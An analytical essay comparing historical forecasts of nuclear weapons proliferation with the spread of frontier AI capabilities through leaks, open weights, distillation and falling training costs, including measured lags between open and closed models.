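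That 1966 estimate also no longer counted any developed country among the top suspects. This was a sensible response to the test, since the estimate's short list of poorer countries turned out to be good.

Leonard Beaton reacted very differently. In 1962 he and John Maddox had been relatively optimistic, thinking that the right incentives could persuade capable states not to build the bomb. Four years later, in *Must the Bomb Spread?*, he suggested that eight more states might have it between 1975 and 1985: Canada, West Germany, Sweden, Switzerland, Italy, Egypt, Pakistan and South Africa. Another sixteen might join them by 1995, including Greece, Finland, Indonesia and Mexico, for a total of 32. He acknowledged that arms control could change this.

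His total allowed for eight nuclear powers by 1975, three more than in 1966. Two more states got the bomb, so he was close. He was wrong about the decades after that and about which states would build weapons. The 1962 table had listed Canada, Sweden and Switzerland as opposed to having a national nuclear force, although Sweden and Switzerland were still debating it. China's bomb had no obvious bearing on Swiss or Canadian opinion, so it was a poor reason to move either country from one list to the other.

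Alarm about proliferation may have helped prevent the spread that forecasters predicted. Miller (2015) argues that fear of nuclear dominoes after the Chinese test led the United States to strengthen its nonproliferation policy between 1964 and 1968 and to conclude the Non-Proliferation Treaty. This excuses Beaton's long-range figures better than the committee's forecast of a "matter of months", because those months had passed well before there was a treaty.

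### India's test of 1974

India called its test of May 1974 a peaceful nuclear explosion. In August the American agencies issued a special estimate, *Prospects for Further Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1974), which held that politics would decide how far the bomb spread. Its judgements on particular countries can be compared with what happened:

| Country | Judgement in August 1974 | Outcome |
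|---|---|---|
| Israel | Had already produced weapons | Right |
| India | Likely to make weapons covertly | Did so, though years later |
| Taiwan | Able to make a device in five years or so, and probably heading towards weapons | Never built one |
| Argentina | Even chance of choosing to build | Never built one |
| South Africa | More worrying as a supplier; unlikely to face a serious enough threat in the 1970s | Built six warheads |
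| Pakistan and Iran | At least ten years away without help, but with the strongest motives of the slower group | Pakistan built weapons, Iran has not |
| West Germany, Sweden, Canada, Italy | Unlikely to be moved by India | Right |
| Japan | Most agencies: no, barring a major new threat. Air Force and Navy intelligence: a strong chance | Never built one |

This record is better than that of forecasts based on industrial capacity. The agencies correctly predicted that an Indian bomb would matter little to the rich countries that had chosen not to build their own, but they were less accurate about the countries they thought were wavering.

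Forecasts then became more pessimistic. The CIA's *Managing Nuclear Proliferation* (1975), a research study that did not represent the agency's official view, titled its first chapter "Further proliferation seems inevitable". It described the ten years after China's test as an equilibrium that India had ended. It listed ten states that "could conceivably graduate" to nuclear explosives by 1985: Taiwan, South Korea, Pakistan, Argentina, Brazil, Libya, South Africa, Iran, Egypt and Spain. Only Pakistan and South Africa built weapons, and by most accounts only South Africa did so by 1985.

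The study had reasons for pessimism besides India's test. Fifty states had some kind of civilian nuclear power installation, and suppliers were competing to sell more. The list was also better than two out of ten suggests. Jacques Hymans counts Brazil, Iran and South Korea among the states that launched a bomb project, and Libya bought centrifuges. The analysts had identified states that wanted the bomb, or might later want it, but overestimated how many would succeed in building one.

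Lead times made the same mistake easy. In *Memorandum From the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency*, Iklé told President Ford that South Korea was attempting to develop nuclear weapons and could have a first capability in ten years. Taiwan would probably have one in five years, Argentina could have explosives in ten, and Brazil would follow close behind. Fifty years later, none of the four has nuclear weapons. In December 1975 the intelligence agencies' own update, *Memorandum to Holders of Special National Intelligence Estimate, SNIE 4-1-74* (1975), analysed the "earliest dates" at which a device would be technically feasible for several of these countries. Such dates are easy to misread as forecasts, especially in the year after a test.

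### How far one test should move a forecast

A simple count gives a baseline for judging these reactions. Between the first American bomb in 1945 and China's test in 1964, three states followed the United States: the Soviet Union, Britain and France. That is about 1.6 a decade, or about 2.1 if China is included. The first figure is slightly low because it stops just before a test, and the second is slightly high because it stops just after one, so the true rate was probably in between.

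China's test should therefore have added at most half a state per decade to the forecast. Two states, Israel and India, followed in the next decade.

The calculation assumes that the chance of a newcomer is the same every year, whatever happened the year before. With 2.1 newcomers expected in ten years, the chance of eight or more is then about one in 700. Beaton's forecast was eight in one decade and sixteen in the next. Four events are too few to estimate the rate precisely, but the 90 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.7 to 4.8 newcomers a decade, still well below eight.

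The rate at which countries acquired the bomb fell after India's 1974 test, although alarmed forecasters had expected it to climb. They thought that one country's bomb would cause the next and that reactors were making bombs easier to build every year. Both beliefs were reasonable in 1965. By the time of India's test, six countries had followed the United States in 29 years, which was again about 2.1 a decade. South Africa was the only clear newcomer in the next ten years, and there have been three in the 52 years since 1974, or about 0.6 a decade. Assuming a constant rate gave too high a forecast for the long run, but it was much closer than forecasts of a rising rate.

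Forecasters also react unevenly to good and bad news. Pelopidas (2011), in *The Oracles of Proliferation*, argues that experts remember the states that unexpectedly got the bomb and forget the larger number that unexpectedly did not. Forecasters with this bias would raise their estimates after a test but not lower them after an abstention. By his count, 28 states gave up their nuclear ambitions and ten crossed the nuclear threshold. Between 1991 and 1998 no state crossed it, and three former Soviet republics gave up the weapons they had inherited. When South Africa announced in 1993 that it had dismantled its arsenal, intelligence agencies stayed suspicious long after inspections had ended.

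### The LLaMA leak and the Google memo

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, in February 2023 and offered the weights to approved researchers. Within about a week, somebody had posted them online. By the end of March, university groups had adapted the smaller versions into chatbots. The best known, Vicuna, had 13 billion parameters. Its makers reported that it cost about $300 to train and reached more than 90 per cent of ChatGPT's quality, as judged by GPT-4.

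In May the research firm SemiAnalysis published an internal memo by a Google engineer under the title "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI", a moat being a lasting advantage over competitors. The engineer thought Google's models were still slightly better but free models were closing the gap very quickly. He wrote that outsiders were doing with $100 and 13 billion parameters what Google struggled to do with $10 million and 540 billion. He also doubted people would pay for a restricted model when a free one was about as good.

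The $300 paid only for the last step of making Vicuna, which was built on LLaMA, a model that Meta had already trained. Meta reported 135,168 chip-hours for the 13-billion-parameter version. At $2 an hour, that is about $270,000, some 900 times the figure people were quoting. The larger versions of LLaMA cost more, and none of them was as good as GPT-4, which had come out seven weeks before the memo became public.

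The memo was right that open models would catch up to a given level of ability. DeepSeek-V3, which anyone can download, passed GPT-4 on Epoch AI's index 21 months after GPT-4's release. But the memo's forecast about the frontier has done badly so far. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic still sell access to their best models, and Google, which the engineer thought was badly placed, led Epoch's index in late 2025.

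The leak did little to turn other organisations into frontier developers, because the weights did not come with the chips or staff needed to train the next model. Mistral, founded that spring, drew more on its founders' experience than on the leaked weights, since two of the three had helped write the LLaMA paper. 01.AI trained its own model using LLaMA's published architecture, but later stopped competing at the frontier.

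### DeepSeek-R1 and its cost

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model, meaning one that works through a problem at length before it answers. R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on several mathematics and coding tests. A week later Nvidia's shares fell 17 per cent in a day, which took almost $600 billion off the company's value, the largest one-day loss any American company had suffered. The investor Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment".

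Many commentators concluded that frontier models had become cheap, and that the American companies were wasting their money on chips. They usually cited a cost of about $6 million. That figure came from DeepSeek's report on V3, the model from which it had made R1, and it is one of several that a reader could choose:

| What the figure covers | Amount | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| The extra training that turned V3 into R1 | $294,000 | DeepSeek, in September 2025 |
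| The final training run of V3 | $5.6 million | DeepSeek, in December 2024 |
| The servers available to DeepSeek | about $1.6 billion | Estimate by SemiAnalysis, January 2025 |
| Running those servers | about $0.9 billion | Estimate by SemiAnalysis, January 2025 |

The second figure assumes a rent of $2 an hour for each chip. DeepSeek stated in its report what the figure left out, so the misreading was not the company's fault. The two larger figures are an outsider's estimates. They overstate what V3 cost because they include equipment that DeepSeek could use for many models and for serving customers.

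A fairer figure for the whole V3 project lies in between. Ben Cottier estimated that the whole GPT-3 project cost about four times as much as its final training run, and the same ratio would put V3 at about $23 million. This is only a guess, since DeepSeek may have wasted more or less than OpenAI did. That would still be cheap, but it leaves out the earlier spending that put DeepSeek in a position to try, such as the cluster of about 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips that the hedge fund behind it had built before the American export ban of October 2022.

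Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in an essay that month that V3 was roughly where the trend predicted. By his estimate, the cost of a given level of ability had been falling by a factor of about four a year, and V3 came close to American models that were seven to ten months older. Amodei was a competitor and was using the essay to argue for stricter export controls, so he had reasons to play the achievement down. But his claim can be checked against Cottier's earlier finding that the cost of the final training run fell about sevenfold in the two years between GPT-3 and its first replications. At either rate, a much cheaper model of about GPT-4's standard was to be expected by the end of 2024.

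The market's reaction did not last. Nvidia had more than recovered its loss by July 2025, when it became the first company worth $4 trillion. Developers used the savings from cheaper training to build larger models. Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4, released that month, took roughly 150 times as much computing as training V3.

### Who reached the frontier afterwards

If R1 had shown that anyone could now build a frontier model, more countries should have started building them. Days after R1's release, India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said Indian developers could have their own foundation model within months, but no Indian model was in Microsoft's top 200 at the end of the year.

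All seven states with a model on that list had developers training large models before R1. LG in South Korea and AI21 Labs in Israel had announced models on GPT-3's scale in 2021. Less than a year is a short time for a new country to join them, and some national projects had only just received their funding. But R1's weights and methods were public from the day it was released, and the claim had been that building such a model was now quick as well as cheap.

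Among firms, neither xAI's rise nor Meta's recovery was cheap. Both companies bought chips on a huge scale.

Other Chinese firms did keep up with DeepSeek, and Alibaba and Moonshot were level with it on Epoch's index at the end of 2025. Forecasters who had put China years behind were right to change their minds. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, said in May 2024 that America was probably two or three years ahead, but by December he was saying that China had caught up remarkably over the previous six months. Epoch's measurements, which put the lag in months rather than years, support his later view. Evidence that the gap was small was available before R1, just as evidence from the calcium shipments was available before the Soviet test.

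### One actor, or an easier task?

When a country succeeds unexpectedly, forecasters may have underestimated it or overestimated how hard the task is. They should revise one country's forecast in the first case and every country's in the second. Beaton in effect treated China's bomb as evidence that the task was easier than he had thought, and raised his estimates for countries as different as Finland and Mexico.

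How much a surprise should change forecasts for other states depends on whether they share the newcomer's advantages. The Soviet Union alone had spies inside the American project, captured German scientists, and more uranium than anyone in Washington believed. But after 1945 every government knew that a bomb could be made to work and could read the American government's published account of how it had built one. The 1949 test was therefore mostly evidence about the Soviet Union, and to a lesser extent about every other state. DeepSeek had its early stock of chips, a rich parent and good engineers, but it also had methods that it published for others to use.

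Later events can then settle much of the doubt. Suppose, for illustration, that before R1 a forecaster gave a 20 per cent chance that frontier training had become cheap enough for firms almost anywhere. A model like R1 from a little-known firm was 90 per cent likely that year if it had, and still 30 per cent likely if it had not, because one of the dozens of well-funded firms might produce one anyway. Once R1 appears, the forecaster should raise the 20 per cent to 0.18 ÷ (0.18 + 0.24), or about 43 per cent, so a large change is justified.

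Suppose that a year passes and no firm from a new country reaches the frontier. The chance of that is 10 per cent if training has become cheap everywhere and 70 per cent if it has not. The estimated probability that training has become cheap everywhere then falls to about 10 per cent, lower than where it started. These numbers are made up, so they can't show how easy it really is to build frontier AI, but they illustrate why someone who revises sharply in January should be ready to revise sharply again a year later. Most of the people who declared frontier AI cheap in January 2025 never gave a probability that they would have had to revise.

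On the evidence so far, R1 was a good reason to raise forecasts for Chinese developers and to expect that others can match a given level of ability sooner. But it was only weak evidence that India or Brazil would build a frontier model.

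## Where does cheap copying make AI spread faster than the bomb?

Anyone with suitable computers could run R1 the day DeepSeek published it. No nuclear weapon has spread like that, because a state that has a bomb design still has to make or obtain the uranium or plutonium for every warhead. A trained model is a file that can be copied. Moonshot's Kimi K3, one of the largest open-weight models, has 2.8 trillion parameters, so at one byte each it takes up about 2.8 terabytes. That fits on one hard drive and downloads in a little over six hours on a gigabit internet connection.

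Klyman and Piliero (2024) accept in *AI and the A-bomb* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists) that both technologies depend on scarce physical inputs, fissile material for a bomb and advanced chips for a model. But other governments can fairly easily notice reactors, fuel, centrifuges and scientists crossing a border, while very little can stop a model from spreading once its developer has released it openly. Klyman and Piliero conclude that governments can limit who builds the leading models but can do almost nothing to contain the finished ones.

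### Five routes

AI capabilities pass from one developer to another in five main ways:

| Route | What the recipient gets | Main cost | What the recipient still lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published methods | Ideas, settings and proof that something works | Experiments and a full training run | Chips, data and unwritten skills |
| Open weights | A working copy of the model | Chips to run it | Usually the training data and code, and the means to train the next model |
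| Distillation | Some of a stronger model's skills | Queries to the stronger model, then more training | A good model to start from, and any skills the queries missed |
| Staff who move | Tacit knowledge | Salaries | Chips and money |
| Theft of weights | A working copy of a model its developer kept closed | An espionage operation | The same as with open weights |

Sometimes the most useful thing a follower learns is that something can be done. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay on whether developers with few chips can compete, reports that a small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's protein-structure model, within seven months of its release. Several laboratories built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek's R1 used about a tenth of o1's training compute, though the figure for o1 is speculative.

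Followers still have to find out for themselves what works. The Chinese firms MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs, so other people's papers have not removed the need for trial and error. A new training run may also take three months, during which the leaders keep advancing. The leaders read their rivals' papers too, so publication also helps them.

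Publishing a model's weights gives everyone its full capability at once. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), by Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, lists the benefits and dangers. Users can run an open model privately and adapt it, and the developer can't change it or switch it off. But users can also strip out its safeguards, and nobody can take the copies back.

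Open models are also often much cheaper to use. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI paid $12.50 a task for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. According to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), one software executive said open-weight use had surged over the previous quarter because the leading models were "too expensive".

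Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In 2024, for example, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and assembled 10,750 examples to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a November 2026 Reuters report in The Straits Times, describes this and several similar projects.

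A distilled model can keep much of its teacher's skill if it is not too small. Epoch AI compares R1 with versions of Qwen trained on R1's outputs. R1 scored 80 per cent on AIME, a mathematics competition, and 72 per cent on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The Qwen version with 32 billion parameters scored 73 and 62 per cent, and the one with 1.5 billion scored 29 and 34 per cent.

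A developer can distill R1 using about 4 billion tokens (word fragments) of its output, whereas DeepSeek reported training V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens. But the developer needs a good base model first. Distillation also covers only part of the training behind reasoning skills, which usually requires a model to learn from its own large-scale trial and error.

Staff who change employers bring skills that documents leave out, which is how xAI and Xiaomi started so quickly. But staff can also move to the leading labs, which pay more. By Epoch's figures, early-career researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Epoch also thinks most Chinese researchers who go to American institutions stay there.

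Stealing a closed model's weights would remove the lag behind it for a while. Soviet engineers needed four years to turn Klaus Fuchs's description into a bomb, but stolen weights would be more like a stolen warhead that the thief could copy for free. The best-known criminal case concerns AI trade secrets rather than weights. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that in 2024 the Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for stealing such secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies. A successful theft of weights might never become public, so a forecaster can't estimate a base rate from the known cases.

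### How far behind open models are

The United States first tested a nuclear weapon four years before the Soviet Union and nineteen years before China. Epoch AI estimates that the best open models were on average four months behind the best closed ones between January and May 2026.

To get that figure, Epoch found the open model with the highest score on its index for each day. It then found the latest date on which the best model at the time was not significantly better than that open model. The lag for each day is the number of days since that date, and Epoch averaged the lags.

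The result depends heavily on how Epoch defines "significantly". Scores on the index are uncertain, so Epoch recalculated them many times from random resamples of the benchmark results. It counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the older closed model in at least 5 per cent of these recalculations. If the open model's best-estimate score has to be higher than the closed model's, the lag grows from four months to six.

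AISI measured the lag in hacking skills in two ways. It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which ranged from those a technically minded beginner could do to those that need an expert. It also had models attack simulated networks from start to finish without help. One of these attacks, on a company network, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model tried it ten times.

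Z.ai's open model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On the simulated networks, it only matched Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months old. AISI therefore put open models' lag at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for those released between January and September 2025. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has few such networks.

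CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, also measured GLM-5.2 and judged its overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) calculated GLM-5.2's lag from Artificial Analysis's benchmark index. In October, Epoch AI added an estimate for the next version, GLM-5.3, to *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings. That estimate uses a cyber-only version of Epoch's own index.

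| Test | Open model | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general index | Best available each day, January to May 2026 | 4 months (6 on the stricter rule) |
| Artificial Analysis index | GLM-5.2 | 3.4 months |
| CAISI, overall | GLM-5.2 | about 6 months |
| AISI, short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | nearly 7 months |
| Epoch AI, cyber index | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

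These lags are all far shorter than the nuclear ones, but the two are not quite comparable. The Soviet Union needed four years to build its own bomb, so the closest AI comparison is with other developers that build their own models, such as the Chinese developers that have trailed by an average of seven months. By that measure, AI has spread about seven times as fast. The difference is much larger for a state that builds nothing. Brazil never got a bomb, but it can run a model four to seven months behind the best without training one.

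### Why the real gap may be larger

Developers can tune their models to score well on popular tests. Epoch AI thinks open developers may do this more than closed ones, since open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions are unpublished. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* concluded that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. Part of that discrepancy could come from how the models are tested. Some testers run open models through outside hosting companies, and a badly configured host can make a model look worse than it is.

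Models with matching test scores may not be equally useful either. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an analysis for SemiAnalysis, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) claim that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, although it had matched o1 on several tests. That is surely an exaggeration, but they also think that Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 can do many of the coding tasks that earn Anthropic its money. The gap in usefulness may therefore have been larger than the benchmark gap in early 2025 and smaller since.

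Closed developers also keep some models secret, as DeepMind did with Gopher for a year. When they do, open models are further behind the real frontier than outsiders can measure.

The gap in points also suggests a lag longer than four months. Epoch found that open models were on average 8 points behind on its index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. The two estimates differ mostly because the method behind the four-month figure resolves uncertainty in the open model's favor.

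All these lags measure how long ago the leaders had the follower's present ability. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 distinguishes this from how long the follower will need to reach the leaders' present ability. Forecasters usually want the second number, which can be much larger after a sudden advance. In June 2026 GLM-5.2 scored 51 on Artificial Analysis's index, level with a closed model 3.4 months old, but Anthropic's newest model, Claude Fable 5, already scored 60. For the same reason, AISI warned that its results could not predict whether open models would match the large jumps in hacking ability that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made in April.

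Extending a trend in the lag of open models is also risky. In mid-2026 the software company Doubleword drew a straight line through the lag on a single benchmark and found that it reached zero on 3 December. In *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (2026), the company then warned that evidence from one benchmark was incomplete and repeated the exercise for 18 benchmarks. Seven weeks before the date, Epoch's cyber index still showed open models six to seven months behind.

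### Why a copy doesn't make a builder

Nearly every state can now have a copy of the weights of an AI model that is months old, but very few have the compute, people and organisation to train the next one. For nuclear weapons, having the bomb and being able to build it usually went together, and the main exceptions were the three former Soviet republics that inherited warheads.

A copied model also becomes less useful as the frontier advances. A bomb built to a 1945 design would still deter an invader today, but a state that copied the best open model in August 2025 and then stopped would have been far behind by the following summer. To catch up, it would have to copy again, and the original developers would decide whether and when it could. Ageing doesn't matter for some purposes. For example, a model that can find weaknesses in old software can still do so when better models exist.

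A state that copies a model's weights doesn't have to train it again, but it still needs chips to use the model widely. At one byte per parameter, Kimi K3's weights alone would fill the memory of 35 Nvidia H100 chips. A ministry could afford that. Serving a whole country, or running thousands of copies as research assistants, would take a large data centre, so the states with the most chips would still get the most out of the same weights. Smaller models ease this constraint somewhat. In August 2025, Epoch found that models small enough for consumer graphics cards matched the best models from a year or less earlier.

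The supply of open models depends on a few companies, whose policies change. In July 2024 Mark Zuckerberg published an essay called "Open Source AI is the Path Forward", but in April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark without its weights, though it planned to offer open versions eventually. Alibaba has also moved towards closed releases. Baidu, by contrast, opened its ERNIE 4.5 model after R1's success.

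If Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek all stopped publishing their models, open models would quickly fall further behind the frontier. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, from August 2025, scored 141 on Epoch's index, 11 points below Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 from April 2026. States could keep using the copies already in circulation and would lose only later improvements.

### The dispute over distillation

A developer can refuse to publish its weights, but if it sells access to a model, customers can collect the model's answers and train their own models on them, a method called distillation. On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with its Claude models. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (Anthropic, 2026) reports more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic called distillation a legitimate method that leading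 laboratories routinely use on their own models, but said the three firms had broken its terms of service and its ban on use from China. None of them had replied publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*.

In April, a White House memo accused entities based mainly in China of using tens of thousands of proxy accounts to copy American models. In July, days after Moonshot released Kimi K3, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said he had information that the company had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop it, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. That week, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called K3 "pretty good" but said it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had trained on OpenAI's outputs, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*. By 30 September, OpenAI was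 accusing Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*.

The most detailed official account is a joint advisory that the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued on 8 September. According to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026), the agencies said six firms (DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai) had extracted billions of tokens since 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) quotes the agencies calling distillation the "critical core" of the firms' development strategy.

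According to Caixin Global's *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds* (2026), the agencies also argued that DeepSeek's claim to have needed very little computing power was false because the company had used distilled data to train R1. Distillation would help explain how DeepSeek managed with so little compute of its own, but it doesn't show that the company used more than it reported.

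China's Ministry of Commerce called the allegations groundless the next day. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), published in the state-run Global Times, reports that a spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique used by developers everywhere, including American ones, and accused Washington of a double standard. CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* points out that, in its earlier reply about Kimi K3, the ministry had both denied that Chinese companies distilled American models and argued that the practice was widespread in both countries.

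Chinese researchers have openly described using American models to make training data, according to a November Reuters report that reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company filings and official documents. Researchers from Alibaba had used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate material for smaller Qwen models. But published papers can't confirm the alleged fraudulent accounts or how much data the firms took. The American companies that hold the best evidence on those points compete with the accused firms and want the government to act. A Chinese compliance specialist told Caixin that the American companies had lobbied rather than sued because neither country's law clearly defines distillation.

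Forecasters mainly need to know how much of China's short lag is due to distillation. An American official told Reuters that Washington considered it the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work said it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Reuters also reported that distillation can't reproduce a leading model's full capabilities or remove the need for advanced chips. Kratsios's accusation also suggests that distillation isn't enough, since he alleged that Moonshot had obtained banned Nvidia chips as well.

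In its essay, Epoch AI guesses that distillation lets a developer get by with several times less compute, which helps a lot but probably doesn't make up for having a tenth of the leaders' compute. It calls the evidence patchy. Its examples measure different things, such as savings in data or parameters, and the gains vary greatly between benchmarks.

Kratsios argued in April that models built on distillation may not hold up as American firms get better at stopping distillation. If he is right, China's lag should grow when those firms restrict access to their best models. If Chinese engineering matters more than distillation, the lag should hardly change. Nobody has yet had time to test this properly.

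### Cheaper to match, dearer to lead

The cost of reaching a fixed level of capability keeps falling because chips improve and developers learn to get more out of each operation. DeepSeek-V3 came out 21 months after GPT-4 and scored slightly higher on Epoch's index with about a sixth of the training compute. That is a nearly threefold drop per year in compute alone.

Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, scored 148 using about 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Six months earlier, xAI's Grok 4 had scored 147 using roughly 86 times as much. This comparison overstates Kimi's advantage. The Grok figure is speculative, Epoch thinks Grok 4 was inefficient for its size, and the Kimi figure leaves out any compute that American firms spent on models Moonshot may have learned from. But the direction is the same in both comparisons.

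Meanwhile the leaders keep spending more. If the cost of a frontier model grows by a factor of *g* each year, the model that led *L* years ago cost 1/*g*^*L* as much as today's leading model. If the cost of reaching any fixed level of capability falls by a factor of *a* each year, matching that older model now costs 1/*a*^*L* of what it originally cost. Staying *L* years behind therefore costs 1/(*ga*)^*L* as much as building today's leading model.

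Take *a* as 4, which was Dario Amodei's estimate, and *g* as 2.5, which is within the range that Woodward and Rogoyski report. Then *ga* is 10:

| Lag behind the leader | Share of the leader's cost |
|---|---|
| 4 months | 46% |
| 7 months | 26% |
| 12 months | 10% |
| 24 months | 1% |

The cost of reaching a given AI capability falls fourfold a year, so a state that wants only today's capability can wait two years and pay about 6 per cent of today's cost (1 ÷ 4²). That will be 1 per cent of what the leader is spending by then, because the leader's costs grow 2.5-fold a year. A developer that stays a year behind pays only 10 per cent of the leader's cost, but its own costs also grow 2.5-fold a year. The number of organisations able to train a model as good as GPT-4 can therefore rise every year while the number able to train the best model stays small.

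The calculation also helps with the dispute over distillation. China has about a fifth of America's compute. If Chinese developers had a fifth of the leaders' budget, they should be about eight months behind, which is close to the measured gap of seven months. The earlier estimate of 16 months was too long because it was based only on chips and left out better methods.

Z.ai's short lag is harder to explain. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, so Z.ai should be at least a year behind, but GLM-5.2 was four to seven months behind. A threefold gain from distillation would bring the predicted lag down to about six months. Unusually good engineering would have the same effect, and some of the difference may come from benchmarks that overstate how good open models are. The growth rates are also rough, so this is only weak support for Epoch's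 guess of a several-fold gain.

### Which forecasts to raise

Because models can be copied, forecasts should show more states able to use a given capability, and sooner. For a capability that closed models already have, a reasonable starting point is that any state with a few dozen advanced chips will have it within four to ten months. Most of the lags measured since 2025 fall in that range.

Hacking ability has since provided a test of how quickly AI capabilities spread. Mythos Preview made its jump in hacking ability in April 2026. In May, Amodei estimated that China was 6 to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. By the end of September, less than six months after the jump, Anthropic was warning that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 rivalled Mythos at hacking. Anthropic has an interest in raising alarm about Chinese models, but Epoch AI separately estimated a similar lag of six to seven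 months. Epoch also found that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each.

If the open developers stopped publishing, the range would be too short, and the dates would slip by however long other firms took to fill the gap. A forecaster should state that the range depends on continued publication, since a handful of companies in one country could end it.

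Copying should hardly change forecasts of who will set the frontier. Published methods and distillation help a follower catch up, but they don't put it ahead, because there is nobody ahead of the leader to copy. Moonshot said on its website that K3 still trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, as CyberScoop noted. Catching up does make it easier to overtake the leaders with a new idea, so copying modestly raises the chance that a Chinese developer will lead one day. Copying helps most in countries that already have engineers and a large stock of chips.

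India and Brazil have gained a great deal as users, but downloading a model gives them neither the staff nor the compute to train a better one. Free models may reduce the number of builders, since a government that can download a good one will find it harder to justify paying for its own.

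## Is the nuclear record a sound guide to AI?

Nuclear forecasters gave too much weight to technical capacity, neglected organisational difficulty and over-reacted to surprises. AI forecasters can learn from these three errors only if they really were errors. The forecasts may have frightened governments into preventing the proliferation they predicted, in which case a high forecast was a useful warning. Critics of the comparison also argue that AI is too different from nuclear weapons for any lesson to carry over.

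### How alarm became policy

Fear that the bomb would spread did change American policy. Lavoy describes three responses by the Kennedy administration. It negotiated for a test ban, which McNamara thought necessary but not sufficient to keep the number of nuclear states small. It proposed a nuclear force shared among NATO members to give West Germany less reason to want its own, but the plan failed. It also looked for ways to limit the effect of China's coming bomb, and some officials wanted to attack the Chinese nuclear sites jointly with the Soviet Union, which refused.

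After China's test, the Committee on Nuclear Proliferation followed its warning with proposals. It asked President Johnson to seek a treaty, which was signed in 1968, and to put strong pressure on "significant countries", including West Germany, France, India, Japan, Israel, Egypt and Sweden. It wanted economic penalties prepared in advance that were strong enough to reverse a decision to build. It also proposed promising India American action against a nuclear attack if India agreed not to acquire the bomb, and withdrawing American assurances from Israel if Israel built one.

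In Asterisk, Robichaud attributes the low number of nuclear states to security guarantees, international controls, the threat of sanctions or force, and a norm against acquiring the bomb. Miller, discussing the 1960s, accepts that only India built an arsenal in response to China's test, but says this was largely because the United States saw the danger and worked to stop the others.

The gloomiest warnings were also conditional. Kennedy's applied only if the test-ban talks failed, and the committee's only if the United States did not act soon. Lavoy and Robichaud both leave out Kennedy's condition when they retell his forecast, which makes it look worse than it was.

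The forecasters could have been wrong about the causes of proliferation and still have done some good. American analysts overpredicted proliferation partly because they focused on what states could build, and the same estimates gave presidents a reason to act.

### Telling a false forecast from one that prevented itself

Policy can excuse a forecast for being too high only if the policy was adopted after the forecast was made and before its deadline. The United States had protected its NATO allies since 1949, so forecasters writing in 1957 and 1960 should have allowed for that guarantee. The five-year forecast in the National Planning Association's 1960 study ended in 1965, three years before the Non-Proliferation Treaty. By then Canada had chosen not to build a bomb, and Swedish opinion had turned against one by October 1964. Later policy therefore does not excuse these forecasts for being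 too high.

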